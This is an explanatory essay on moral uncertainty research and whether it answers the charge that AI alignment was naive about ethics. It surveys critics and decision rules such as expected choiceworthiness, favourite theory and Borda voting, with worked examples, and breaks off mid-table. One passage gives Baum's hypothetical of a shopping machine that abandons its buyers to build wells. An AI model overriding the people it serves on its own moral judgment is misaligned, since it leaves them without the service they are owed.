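# Moral Uncertainty Research and the Charge That AI Alignment Was Naive About Ethics, up to 2022

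## What critics meant by calling AI alignment naive about ethics

AI alignment is the research field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people want them to, or as they should. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised its central worry in 1960, when he warned that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. *Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025) divides the problem into a normative half, what a system should be aligned with, and a technical half, how to align it. The halves depend on each other, because the choice of target affects which methods will work.

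Several authors have complained that the field worked hard on the technical half of alignment but handled the normative half without adequate moral philosophy. This complaint, in its various forms, is the naivety charge. Researchers on moral uncertainty study how someone should act when she does not know which moral theory is true, and before 2022 a few people applied their methods to AI. Whether this work answers the charge depends on what the critics meant, which varied.

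### Machine ethics, moral theories and moral uncertainty

Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), distinguish alignment from the related field of machine ethics by aim. Machine ethicists try to build ethical theories into machines, while alignment researchers develop techniques that make systems behave as humans intend. The boundary is vague, as Baum also notes, and some projects claim to belong to both fields. The distinction matters for judging the naivety charge because critics of alignment often take their examples from machine ethics.

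A normative theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Utilitarians judge an act by how much happiness or welfare it produces overall. Deontologists, most famously Immanuel Kant, hold that some duties and prohibitions bind us even when breaking them would do more good. Virtue ethicists begin with the character of the person who acts.

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory, or which single moral claim, is true. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) introduces it with the example of Alice, who has £20. She can eat out or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts, but she does not know whether she may go to the restaurant because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers. Her credence in a theory is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability.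 For example, she might have a credence of 0.6 in a theory that obliges her to donate and 0.4 in one that permits the meal. The choiceworthiness of an option, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Under some theories choiceworthiness can be given a number, while under others options can only be ranked.

Moral uncertainty was a very small research subject in 2020. MacAskill and colleagues counted one book and fewer than twenty articles that had treated it at length in modern times, although Catholic theologians had argued over a similar problem centuries earlier. Around 2015, most moral philosophers had never heard of the subject, so it was not unusual for an alignment researcher to be unaware of it too.

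### Getting an "ought" from an "is"

The word "naivete" comes from Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, three academics at American business schools. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they complained that researchers had attended to the "A" in "value alignment" and neglected the "V". They were referring to the naturalistic fallacy, which they understand as trying to draw a normative conclusion from premises that contain nothing normative. For example, "Few people tell the truth" does not support "not telling the truth is ethical". They wrote that this mistake signals "a form of epistemic naivete", and repeated the phrase in their journal article, *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021).

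They also state the rule formally. Let Np mean that the premises include something normative, Nc that the conclusion is normative, and Gc that the premises alone ground the conclusion. For every argument, then:

(Nc ∧ Gc) → Np

Therefore, if an argument's premises contain nothing normative, either its conclusion is not normative or the normative part of the conclusion is unsupported. An example of the second case is "Few people tell the truth, so either not everyone is truthful or deception is ethical." The argument is logically valid, but its premise does not support the claim that deception is ethical.

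The word "values" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) separates what people find desirable, which researchers can observe, from ethical principles, which observation alone cannot supply. Inverse reinforcement learning, a technique by which a system infers preferences from behaviour, can reveal only what people find desirable. The paper adds that many designers confuse the two "inadvertently", so it is accusing them of not knowing better.

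These critics use "mimetic alignment" to mean copying values from behaviour, surveys or text, and "anchored alignment" to mean tying the machine to intrinsic values such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, whereas an anchored one would be honest, with the usual exceptions. Their main example of mimetic failure is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned conversation from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist and misogynistic abuse. A robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians did better, but only because the pedestrians behaved well. The critics suggest it might have become a "demon wheelchair" if it had learned on a crowded New York street.

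Kim and colleagues discuss the Moral Machine at greatest length. This MIT Media Lab website collected over 30 million responses to dilemmas about self-driving cars, and one group of researchers used the responses to build a voting system that would pick the option with the most points. Kim and colleagues object that a vote is a poor guide to what is right, and point out that delegates to Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1837 voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the right to vote.

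These cases are weak evidence for the charge against alignment research. Tay was a company's chatbot experiment, the wheelchair was a robotics project, and the Moral Machine is closer to machine ethics and moral psychology. Another team that modelled the Moral Machine data had stated explicitly that it was describing how people judge, not prescribing anything. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and there they object only to the website's title, which they would have preferred to be "Opinions about a Machine".

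One can also avoid the fallacy simply by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, which makes the argument valid. Kim and colleagues responded to this move in each version of their paper. In 2018 they called the premise self-defeating, because people do not want to have the values they observe in others. In 2019 they found it plainly unacceptable, given how commonly people cheat and how many societies have condoned slavery. By 2021 they answered that the original problem returns at a deeper level, since one can ask what facts would justify the premise.

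These are decent replies, but they change the accusation. An engineer who builds a machine to serve its user's preferences holds the normative premise that the machine should defer to the user. She hasn't made a logical error, but she lacks a moral argument for that premise, and a philosopher might argue for deference as easily as against it.

### Hidden assumptions and a weak connection

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni criticize how AI researchers treat metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. A benchmark is a dataset plus a metric, and a score on it means something only if there are correct answers to score against, so researchers who build a benchmark for ethics assume moral realism, the view that there are moral facts which hold whatever anyone thinks. Many philosophers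 reject that view. Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false, and emotivists take them to express attitudes that are neither true nor false. LaCroix and Luccioni object that AI researchers take realism for granted and are "not always cognisant" of the dispute, though they do not argue that realism is wrong.

The usual test cases make the problem worse, because philosophers use them to bring out conflicts between moral views, so they have no agreed answers. In one, a bystander can pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. In another, he can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Some utilitarians would act in both cases, a Kantian would at least refuse to push, and most people in surveys would pull the switch but not push the man.

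This argument is a serious problem for anyone who advertises an ethics score. It applies less directly to alignment research, because a researcher can try to make a system follow its operator's intentions without claiming to measure how ethical it is. But it raises a difficulty for work on moral uncertainty, which assumes that people can be unsure which moral theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues devote a chapter of their book to how such uncertainty fits with views in which moral claims are neither true nor false.

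Vishwanath and Slavkovik make the bluntest criticism, calling alignment's connection with ethics "rather weak". They find that most accounts of value in the alignment literature come from the social sciences and rely on human consensus. Both work in machine ethics, and their short position paper is just as critical of that field. They conclude that neither field is close to securing ethical behaviour from machines. They say alignment researchers avoid ethical theories because philosophers have not agreed on one. They quote Iason Gabriel, who had argued for seeking principles that people with differing beliefs could accept, rather than searching for the true theory.

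If that explanation is right, the weak connection is partly a choice. Baum gives another reason for that choice in a hypothetical case. Philosophers discover the true moral theory, everyone accepts it, and engineers encode it in all their machines. A machine sent to do the Jones family's shopping never comes back. The theory requires helping those in greatest need, so the machine has gone to build wells and distribute medicine. A machine could therefore follow the best moral theory and still fail the people who bought it. A researcher who knows a good deal about moral theory might leave it out of a system for that reason. Both critical papers from 2025 show that the complaint continued after 2022, but they are weaker evidence of what alignment researchers knew before then.

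### Ignorance and formalism

Critics in this literature made two charges against alignment researchers. The charge of ignorance is that the researchers did not use or know normative theory. The charge of formalism is that they turned ethics into a calculation and so misunderstood it.

In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Vallor (2020) accuse alignment researchers of formalism. They argue that these researchers tend to use "computationally friendly concepts" such as utility functions, agent preferences and value optimizers, none of which has ethical significance of its own. They think that advanced systems will be safe and beneficial only if they embody something like virtue or moral character. Reading more moral philosophy would not answer this criticism if researchers then turned everything they read into a utility function.

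The remedies for the two faults pull against each other. Ignorance calls for more moral theory, and an engineer who wants a theory inside a machine will normally have to write it in symbols. On the charge of formalism, the symbols are where the trouble starts. Kim and colleagues ran into this themselves. Having asked for principles with an independent justification in ethical theory, they wrote three such principles in quantified modal logic, a formal language for what is possible or necessary. One is a version of Kant's test of universal law:

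◇ₐP( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) ) )

Here C stands for the agent's reasons and A for the act. The arrow means that an agent takes those reasons to justify the act. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means that agent a can rationally believe what follows. Suppose a man steals a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install security, so he cannot rationally believe that he would still get away with it. The formula is therefore false, and the theft is wrong.

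Fourteen months after the journal article appeared, McDonald (2022) replied in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* that this leaves out much of what matters in Kant. He recalls the worry, which goes back to Hegel, that the universal-law test is an "empty formalism", and so brings a similar charge against an article that had itself accused others of ignorance. A Kantian machine would also have to recognise persons as persons, and to distinguish treating someone as a means from treating him as a mere means. For that it would need ethical insight, which McDonald does not find in the logic. He also offers a counterexample to another of the three principles, which forbids plans inconsistent with the plans of others: if two guests at a party want the last slice of brie, whoever reaches the table first has wronged nobody.

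Moral uncertainty research can be read in the same two ways. Researchers start from utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and their rivals, so they can't be accused of ignoring normative theory. They then assign a probability to each theory and, in many of their methods, a score to each option. A critic worried about ignorance may think this supplies the missing philosophy, while Wallach and Vallor might see another value optimizer with better inputs. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, and separately Tan Zhi-Xuan, raise other objections, which apply more to hedging between theories than to ignorance of them.

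Even the is–ought complaint can apply again, this time to the credences. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether the relevant credences are the ones a person has or the ones she ought to have. If engineers took a machine's credences from an opinion poll, Kim and colleagues could make nearly the same objection that they made to the Moral Machine.

### Four tests

None of these critics spells out what would count as a sufficient reply to the naivety charge as a whole. Four questions, put together from their complaints, can serve as tests:

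1. Does the work use real moral theories? Data about preferences do not qualify, nor does a reward signal that someone has labelled "fairness".
2. Does it represent those theories as their defenders hold them? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2024) points out that a Kantian sorts acts into those that satisfy the categorical imperative and those that violate it, and does not claim that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. A method that needs such a ratio must get it from somewhere other than Kant.
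3. Does it meet philosophical objections? Some philosophers deny that a person's doubts about morality have any bearing on what she ought to do, and a defender of the approach owes them an answer.
4. Did it shape alignment research? A theory that stayed in the philosophy journals tells us what philosophers were thinking about, and little about the field under criticism.

Work that uses real ethical theories and reached alignment researchers would mostly answer the charge of ignorance. The charge of formalism is harder to answer, because the answer depends mainly on how faithfully the work represents those theories and how well it replies to objections.

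Philosophers have debated moral uncertainty in a sustained way only since Ted Lockhart's book of 2000. The main works from then until 2021 are these:

- 2000: Ted Lockhart, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*
- 2006: Jacob Ross, *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism*
- 2009: Andrew Sepielli, *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do*; Nick Bostrom's blog post on the moral parliament
- 2014: Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, *In Defence of My Favourite Theory*; William MacAskill's doctoral thesis
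- 2015: Elizabeth Harman, *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*
- 2016: William MacAskill, *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem*
- 2017: Kyle Bogosian, *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*
- 2020: MacAskill and colleagues, *Moral Uncertainty*; Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord on statistical normalisation
- 2021: Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*; Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*

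## Turning credences in moral theories into a decision

A person who has divided her credence among several moral theories still has to choose one option. MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) whenever the theories supply numbers on a common scale. She would go through four steps:

1. List the moral theories in which she has some credence.
2. Give each theory a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
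3. Score every option for choiceworthiness according to each theory.
4. Multiply each score by the credence in the theory it came from, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

If p₁ is her credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the score of option A according to it, the expected choiceworthiness of A is:

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A)

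The book calls the winning option "appropriate", meaning that a rational and morally conscientious person with those credences would prefer it. It reserves "right" for evaluations under the individual moral theories, and an option can be appropriate even if it is wrong under every one of them.

### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare the main rules using one example. Kira is choosing between pork pie, which she would enjoy most, linguine with clams, and lentil curry, which she would enjoy least. Her credence is split between four views. On the first, only human welfare matters. On the second, the welfare of pigs and many other animals matters too, but that of clams is negligible. On the third, the welfare of all animals matters, including clams. The fourth is deontological and forbids eating pork under any circumstances.

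Newberry and Ord state which dishes each theory permits but give no scores. The scores below are illustrative and rest on the assumption that all four theories share one scale. Under each theory, the dishes that Newberry and Ord say are permissible score highest.

| Theory | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 40% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Vertebrate welfare | 30% | −20 | 2 | 1 |
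| Animal welfare | 10% | −20 | −20 | 1 |
| No pork | 20% | −50 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted averages are then:

- Pork pie: 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−50) = −16.8
- Linguine: 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (−20) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.6
- Curry: 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

Kira should therefore order the curry. Newberry and Ord also think this is the plausible verdict of MEC, and they expect a moral parliament to reach the same verdict.

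Curry has the highest average although Kira is only 30 per cent confident that it is permissible, less than for either other dish. The pork pie would still come last if the no-pork theory scored all three dishes equally. Curry's lead over linguine is much smaller and depends on how bad eating clams is according to a theory in which Kira has 10 per cent credence. If that theory scored linguine at −5 instead of −20, linguine would average 0.9 and beat the curry.

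### Two simpler rules

Kira could avoid this arithmetic by following the theory she finds most credible. Edward Gracely defended this rule, usually known as My Favourite Theory, in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a more elaborate version in 2014. Kira's favourite theory is the human-centred one, at 40 per cent, so she orders the pork pie, even though she is 60 per cent confident that it is wrong.

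The rule is easy to use and never requires her to compare the stakes of one theory with those of another. Its main difficulty is that its recommendation can depend on how she counts theories. Suppose, as Newberry and Ord do, that someone has 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 10 per cent in egoism, the view that each person should pursue her own interests. If she counts utilitarianism as one theory, she follows it. But if she divides her 90 per cent equally among ten varieties of utilitarianism, each gets 9 per cent and egoism becomes her favourite, even though she has only sorted her views more finely.

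Gustafsson and Torpman therefore added a rule for counting theories. Two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if one is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different things. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Tracy, who has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 98 per cent in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She is unsure exactly how much more, so she has 1 per cent credence in each of 98 versions, which differ in a few rare cases. All 98 prescribe the more equal of two distributions. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's rule she must choose the other one, because the versions count as separate theories and she has more credence in utilitarianism than in any one of them.

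Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, answers that this objection depends on one of two assumptions. The first is that the 98 versions really belong together, in which case there is a correct way to group theories and the favourite-theory rule can use it. The second is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, which is a different rule with its own faults. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that counting is arbitrary, but until someone supplies the correct grouping, Tracy is still acting against 98 per cent of her credence.

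The other simple rule, My Favourite Option, is to choose the option most likely to be permissible. Kira is 50 per cent confident that linguine is permissible, because the vertebrate-welfare theory (30 per cent) and the no-pork theory (20 per cent) both allow it. Her confidence is 40 per cent for the pork pie and 30 per cent for the curry, so she orders the linguine. Under this rule, it does not matter whether she counts utilitarianism as one theory or as ten varieties that agree about dinner, because their total credence is the same.

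This rule ignores how wrong an option would be if it were wrong. MacAskill and colleagues show why that matters with the example of Susan, a doctor who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she will survive with a welfare of 50 and Charlotte will die. If Charlotte gets it all, she will recover completely, with a welfare of 100, and Anne will die. If they share it, both will live with a welfare of 49. Susan is sure she should maximise total welfare, but she is evenly divided over whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's or not at all.

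| | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (50%) | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong according to both theories, so neither of the simpler rules allows it. But either alternative gives Susan an even chance of doing something gravely wrong, which most people would call reckless. Under MEC, she should split the drug, even though no theory she takes seriously would recommend it. This is the book's clearest case of hedging, and it shows that MEC is more than a way of deciding which moral theory to believe.

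Gustafsson is not persuaded by objections of this kind. These objections assume that we can compare how much is at stake under different moral theories, and the theories rarely provide a way to do so. The comparison is unusually easy in Susan's case because both theories measure human welfare in the same way. The objection is weaker where the theories have less in common.

He nevertheless gave up the favourite-theory rule because of an argument that needs no such comparison. Suppose someone is evenly divided between two theories and is about to read a paper with a strong new argument for one of them, but she does not know which. Afterwards she will have, say, 0.6 credence in the theory the paper supports. She will then choose between a risky option, which scores 5 by that theory and 1 by its rival, and a safe option, which scores 4 by both. Under the favourite-theory rule, she takes the risky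 option whichever theory the paper supports.

Now suppose that the first theory is true. The paper has a 0.6 chance of supporting it and a 0.4 chance of supporting the rival, so by the first theory's measure her plan has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always choosing the safe option would score 4. The calculation is the same if the second theory is true. She can therefore know in advance that her plan is worse according to every theory she believes might be true. The likeliest-permissible rule leads to the same choices, so it fails in the same way. The example is a little contrived, since her options depend on what the paper says, but Gustafsson gives a more complicated version without that feature.

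### The analogy with uncertainty about facts

The faults of two rivals don't establish that MEC is correct. In *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2020) remark that people often treated MEC as the default without giving much positive argument for it. Their own argument, which the book repeats, starts from expected utility theory, the standard account of how to decide when unsure of the facts. The theory tells a person to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest average.

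MacAskill and colleagues argue that it would be arbitrary to require a different decision rule for uncertainty about moral propositions alone. Nobody thinks that a person needs a new rule for other kinds of proposition, such as those about biology, or for necessary truths as opposed to contingent ones.

The book uses a bet on mathematics to answer the objection that moral truths are special because they hold necessarily. There is a real chance of rain tomorrow, but no chance process decides whether utilitarianism is true. Whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is also a matter of necessity, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still have a credence of about 0.1 that it is, and should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is.

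In another example, Sophie is certain that she must not eat an animal that is a person, but she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a question of fact, or about what makes something a person in the moral sense. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, Sophie might need to find out which kind she had before ordering dinner, and it might even be worth spending a lot of money to do so, which MacAskill and colleagues find bizarre.

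These examples make a good case for treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, though some philosophers reject the analogy altogether. The examples give less support to simple averaging. The book concedes that if the correct theory of decisions under factual uncertainty gives extra weight to risk, as the philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed, then decisions under moral uncertainty should too. The comparison with π also has a gap. The bet pays in dollars whatever the digit turns out to be, but when Kira is unsure about morality, the theories she is unsure about also determine how much each outcome is worth. The analogy supports using her credences as weights, but it doesn't show how to put the scores on one scale. MacAskill and colleagues accept this limit and claim that MEC is correct only where the scores are comparable.

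They also show how rough a real application would be. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor, and that refusing is as bad as walking past a drowning child. Even someone who rejects his argument should have some credence in its conclusion. That gives her a reason to donate, since giving is permissible in any case and keeping the money might be gravely wrong. But she still has to compare the stakes, because she should also have some credence in a view on which she has more reason to spend the money on herself.

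The book puts the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. Most people would think it wrong to refuse to spend that much even if it gave a drowning child only a one-in-ten chance of survival. This suggests that if Singer is right, the stakes are at least ten times as high as if he is wrong, so about 10 per cent credence in his view would be enough to require giving. The intuition is less certain for a one-in-a-hundred chance, and someone with less than 1 per cent credence might be free to keep her money. MacAskill and colleagues call this argument very rough, and it relies throughout on intuitions about drowning children.

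### Fanaticism

In Singer's case, the greater the stakes, the less credence a theory needs in order to decide the matter. MEC puts no limit on this. Suppose that Kira comes across a fifth theory, according to which eating lentil curry is a monstrous wrong, with a score of −10,000, while the other two dishes score 0. She gives it a credence of 0.1 per cent and reduces the others in proportion. The new averages are:

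- Pork pie: 0.999 × (−16.8) + 0.001 × 0 ≈ −16.8
- Linguine: 0.999 × (−0.6) + 0.001 × 0 ≈ −0.6
- Curry: 0.999 × 0.8 + 0.001 × (−10,000) ≈ −9.2

Kira now orders linguine because of a theory that she is 99.9 per cent sure is false. Any score for curry below about −1,400 would have had the same effect. If she cut her credence to one in a million, a score slightly below −1.4 million would be enough. This is the problem of fanaticism. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Such a theory could dominate most of a person's moral decisions even if she barely believed it.

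MacAskill and colleagues discuss a version of the problem with an infinite score. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which scores the lie at +9.99, and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. The natural way to represent an absolute prohibition is with a score of minus infinity. The credence-weighted average for lying is then also minus infinity, however small Doug's credence in absolutism, so he must let ten people die.

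Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem in 2006, suggested either accepting such verdicts or having no more than an infinitesimal credence in fanatical theories. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions in their book. Zero credence would mean that no evidence could ever change Doug's mind, and even an infinitesimal credence is overconfident given that, at least on some readings, Kant and, more recently, Elizabeth Anscombe held absolutist views. Accepting the verdict doesn't work either, because there may not be one. Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have infinities against them, and real choices usually have infinities on both sides, so the averages are undefined. They admit that the problem "breaks MEC" if it is left unsolved.

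Their main reply is that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts. Nobody should be completely certain that there is no infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers, and expected utility theory has trouble with that possibility too. They know of no fully satisfactory solution, but expect that whatever solves the problem for facts will solve it for morality.

This reply works well against a critic who uses expected utility theory for everything except morality, but it does not tell Doug what to do. Work on uncertainty about facts offers no obvious solution either. The usual proposal is to cap how good or bad any option can be, but the book notes that this makes present choices depend oddly on facts about the past. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead which suggests that every approach to uncertainty about facts has some flaw. It is too reckless with small probabilities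 of enormous stakes, too timid about them, or inconsistent in how it ranks options from one choice to the next.

Kira's finite case is harder to judge. If the curry had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing her, nobody would call her a fanatic for avoiding it. She could check that risk by finding out how often people die from eating it, but she has no similar way to check whether −10,000 is the right score on a scale shared with her other theories. Much of what looks wrong with her new verdict comes from that number.

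The book has two further replies, both about how to represent absolutism. One treats it as a mere ranking of options and combines it with other theories by a voting method. The other keeps the infinite gap between lying and saving lives, but assumes that utilitarians and absolutists agree about how bad lying is, rather than about how good it is to save a life. Saving a life is then infinitesimally important to the absolutist, while for the utilitarian saving the ten lives in Doug's case matters far more than avoiding the lie. If Doug is unsure which way to match the scales, he need only have one ninety-ninth as much credence in this version of utilitarianism as he has in absolutism for lying to be the right choice under MEC. MacAskill and colleagues admit that they find the original matching more natural. Their reply gives the humane answer only because Doug takes seriously a second way of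 matching the scales, which he has little independent reason to accept.

### What a theory must supply

A theory can go into the calculation only if it specifies the distances between options as well as their order. Under the theory, it must make sense to ask whether the gap between killing and lying is larger than the gap between lying and withholding a trivial truth. Such a theory measures choiceworthiness on an interval scale, so we can replace each score CW with k × CW + c, where k is positive, just as we can convert Celsius into Fahrenheit.

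A utilitarian can supply these distances by comparing gambles. Suppose he thinks that saving one person for certain is as good as a coin toss between saving nobody and saving two. Then the distance in value between saving nobody and saving one must equal the distance between saving one and saving two. More generally, any theory whose ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory yields an interval scale.

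Kant's theory, which sets no ratio between the wrongs of murder and lying, probably does not satisfy the axioms. According to the book, he ranks lying between murder and failing to help someone in need. One axiom then requires that some gamble between murder and failing to help be exactly as choiceworthy as lying, but a Kantian has no reason to think such a gamble exists. Theories built to fit common-sense intuitions may also violate the axioms, because those intuitions sometimes do.

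The distances must also be comparable across theories. Kira can add 100 to every score in the human-welfare row without affecting her choice, since each dish's average rises by 40. If she instead multiplies that row by ten, the dishes keep the same order and relative gaps under that theory, but linguine now wins with an average of 6.6 against 4.4 for curry. If she multiplies it by fifty, the pork pie wins. The human-welfare theory alone doesn't determine which multiple she should use.

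The no-pork theory is in a worse position, because its adherents hold that eating pork is forbidden but need not think that the wrong has a size. Whoever filled in Kira's table supplied the −50, which accounts for 10 of the 16.8 points by which pork pie falls below zero. MacAskill and colleagues accept the consequence that someone with any credence in Kant's theory cannot use MEC across all the theories she thinks might be true.

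## Moral theories that cannot be put on one scale

Kant's theory ranks options but does not measure how much better one is than another, and the absolutist theory that stopped Doug from lying adds an infinite value to the sum. Other theories give finite differences between options but still cannot be combined in one calculation. For example, a theory of individual rights forbids killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it. MacAskill and colleagues see no intuitive answer to which theory gives this choice more weight. A person needs such an answer, called an intertheoretic comparison, before she can average the theories' scores.

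Comparisons of value between moral theories are hard to make even when the theories are similar. Suppose a utilitarian values a life of n years at n, while a prioritarian values it at √n, so that each extra year adds less than the one before. Both hold that saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one, and Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggested using agreements of this kind to match two theories' scales. If the people are 16 and would each live nine more years, saving one adds √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian and 9 for the utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If they are 64, saving one adds √73 − √64, or about 0.54, for the prioritarian and still 9 for the utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units, which contradicts the first result. Sepielli has since withdrawn the proposal.

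Even when the units of two theories seem to match naturally, treating them as equal can let one theory determine the decision. Brian Hedden imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Total utilitarians would support it because total happiness would double, and average utilitarians would reject it. Someone who counts a unit of total happiness as equal to a unit of average happiness should support the policy under MEC unless she is more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident in the average view. MacAskill and colleagues do not think such results discredit a comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast would ignite the atmosphere. That possibility outweighed everything else at stake, but this gave nobody a reason to think that the end of the world would be less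 bad.

A theory can also hold that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. To compare two options, MEC needs the size of the difference between them on every theory, even if it is zero. If one theory leaves that difference undefined, the weighted sum is undefined too, however small one's credence in the theory. Anyone with the slightest credence in a theory on which all options are incomparable therefore faces only choices between incomparable options, a problem known as infectious incomparability. Newberry and Ord describe it as an acute form of fanaticism, and add that it arises only on one understanding of such theories. Suppose instead that a theory leaves the difference vague, somewhere between −10 and 10. At 1 per cent credence it could shift the total by at most 0.1, so an option with a larger lead from the other theories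 would still come out ahead.

### Looking for a common unit

Some philosophers concluded from these difficulties that hedging is impossible. James Hudson said so explicitly, and Edward Gracely resorted to following one's favourite theory. MacAskill and colleagues think this conclusion is too strong. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals matter still agree about humans, so the value of a human life gives them a common unit. People also make comparisons across moral outlooks in ordinary speech, for example when they say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. It is harder to explain what makes such a comparison true.

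Stefan Riedener, following a suggestion by Ross, explains comparisons between moral theories by facts about how one should act when uncertain. Suppose a person has 10 per cent credence in a theory that favours A and 90 per cent in one that favours B, yet A is the appropriate choice. The gap between A and B must then be at least nine times as large on the first theory as on the second. MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the order of explanation. If Kate has 20 per cent credence in Singer's view about poverty, it seems appropriate for her to donate because so much more seems to be at stake if he is right, and nobody works out those stakes by first knowing what she should do.

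A defender of Riedener could answer that the book derives distances within a theory from how the theory ranks gambles, and that Riedener only extends this method. But utilitarianism ranks gambles over outcomes, and neither it nor Kant's theory ranks a gamble on which of the two is true. The person has to supply that ranking herself, and once she has it, she knows what to do and MEC only checks that her judgements are consistent.

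The philosopher Christian Tarsney compares moral theories through the kinds of reasons they share. If one theory values pleasure and beauty and another values beauty and knowledge, we should presume that reasons to promote beauty are equally strong on both. MacAskill and colleagues test this with three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each value counts equally across the theories, these rates together imply that one unit of pleasure is worth two. Tarsney avoids the contradiction by requiring the person comparing the theories to have some belief that explains why pleasure matters more on one than on another, and by calling her irrational if she has none. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this begs the question, since a sceptic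 about comparisons denies that she needs any such belief.

The book proposes that moral theories share a scale that does not depend on any one of them, much as rival physical theories can assign different masses to the same object. This might explain how a comparison between theories could be true, but it is less helpful for working out which comparison is true.

### Treating theories as voters

In 2016 MacAskill proposed a way to decide without a common unit. A committee can reach a decision even if nobody can compare the strength of its members' preferences, so a person could treat moral theories as voters and weight their votes by her credence. The book illustrates this with Julia, a judge who is very confident that a man accused of murder is innocent. If she acquits him, the crowd outside will riot and several people will die. She can also convict him, or order a retrial that would end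 in an acquittal with much less risk of a riot. Her credence is split three ways:

- 35 per cent in a form of utilitarianism that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal
- 34 per cent in a common-sense view that ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction
- 31 per cent in a deontological theory that ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then conviction

Under both simpler rules, she should convict a man she believes is innocent, even though every theory ranks a retrial first or second.

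The Borda rule uses each theory's whole ranking of the options. Under each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. With three options and no ties, the scores are 2, 0 and −2. Julia multiplies each score by her credence in that theory and adds up the results for each option, which gives 0.68 for a retrial, −0.08 for acquittal and −0.6 for conviction.

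Many voting theorists prefer methods that elect any option able to beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Those methods also favour a retrial, but MacAskill and colleagues reject them because raising one's credence in a theory can make the result worse by that theory's own ranking. In their example, a military commander divides her credence among five theories and uses one such method, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Option D wins. She then hears new arguments for a theory that ranks D above B and raises her credence in it from one-sixteenth to one-quarter, and B wins instead. Such a reversal cannot happen under the Borda rule.

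The price is that the rule ignores distances even when a theory supplies them. Consider three options and two theories:

| | Theory 1 (60%) | Theory 2 (40%) |
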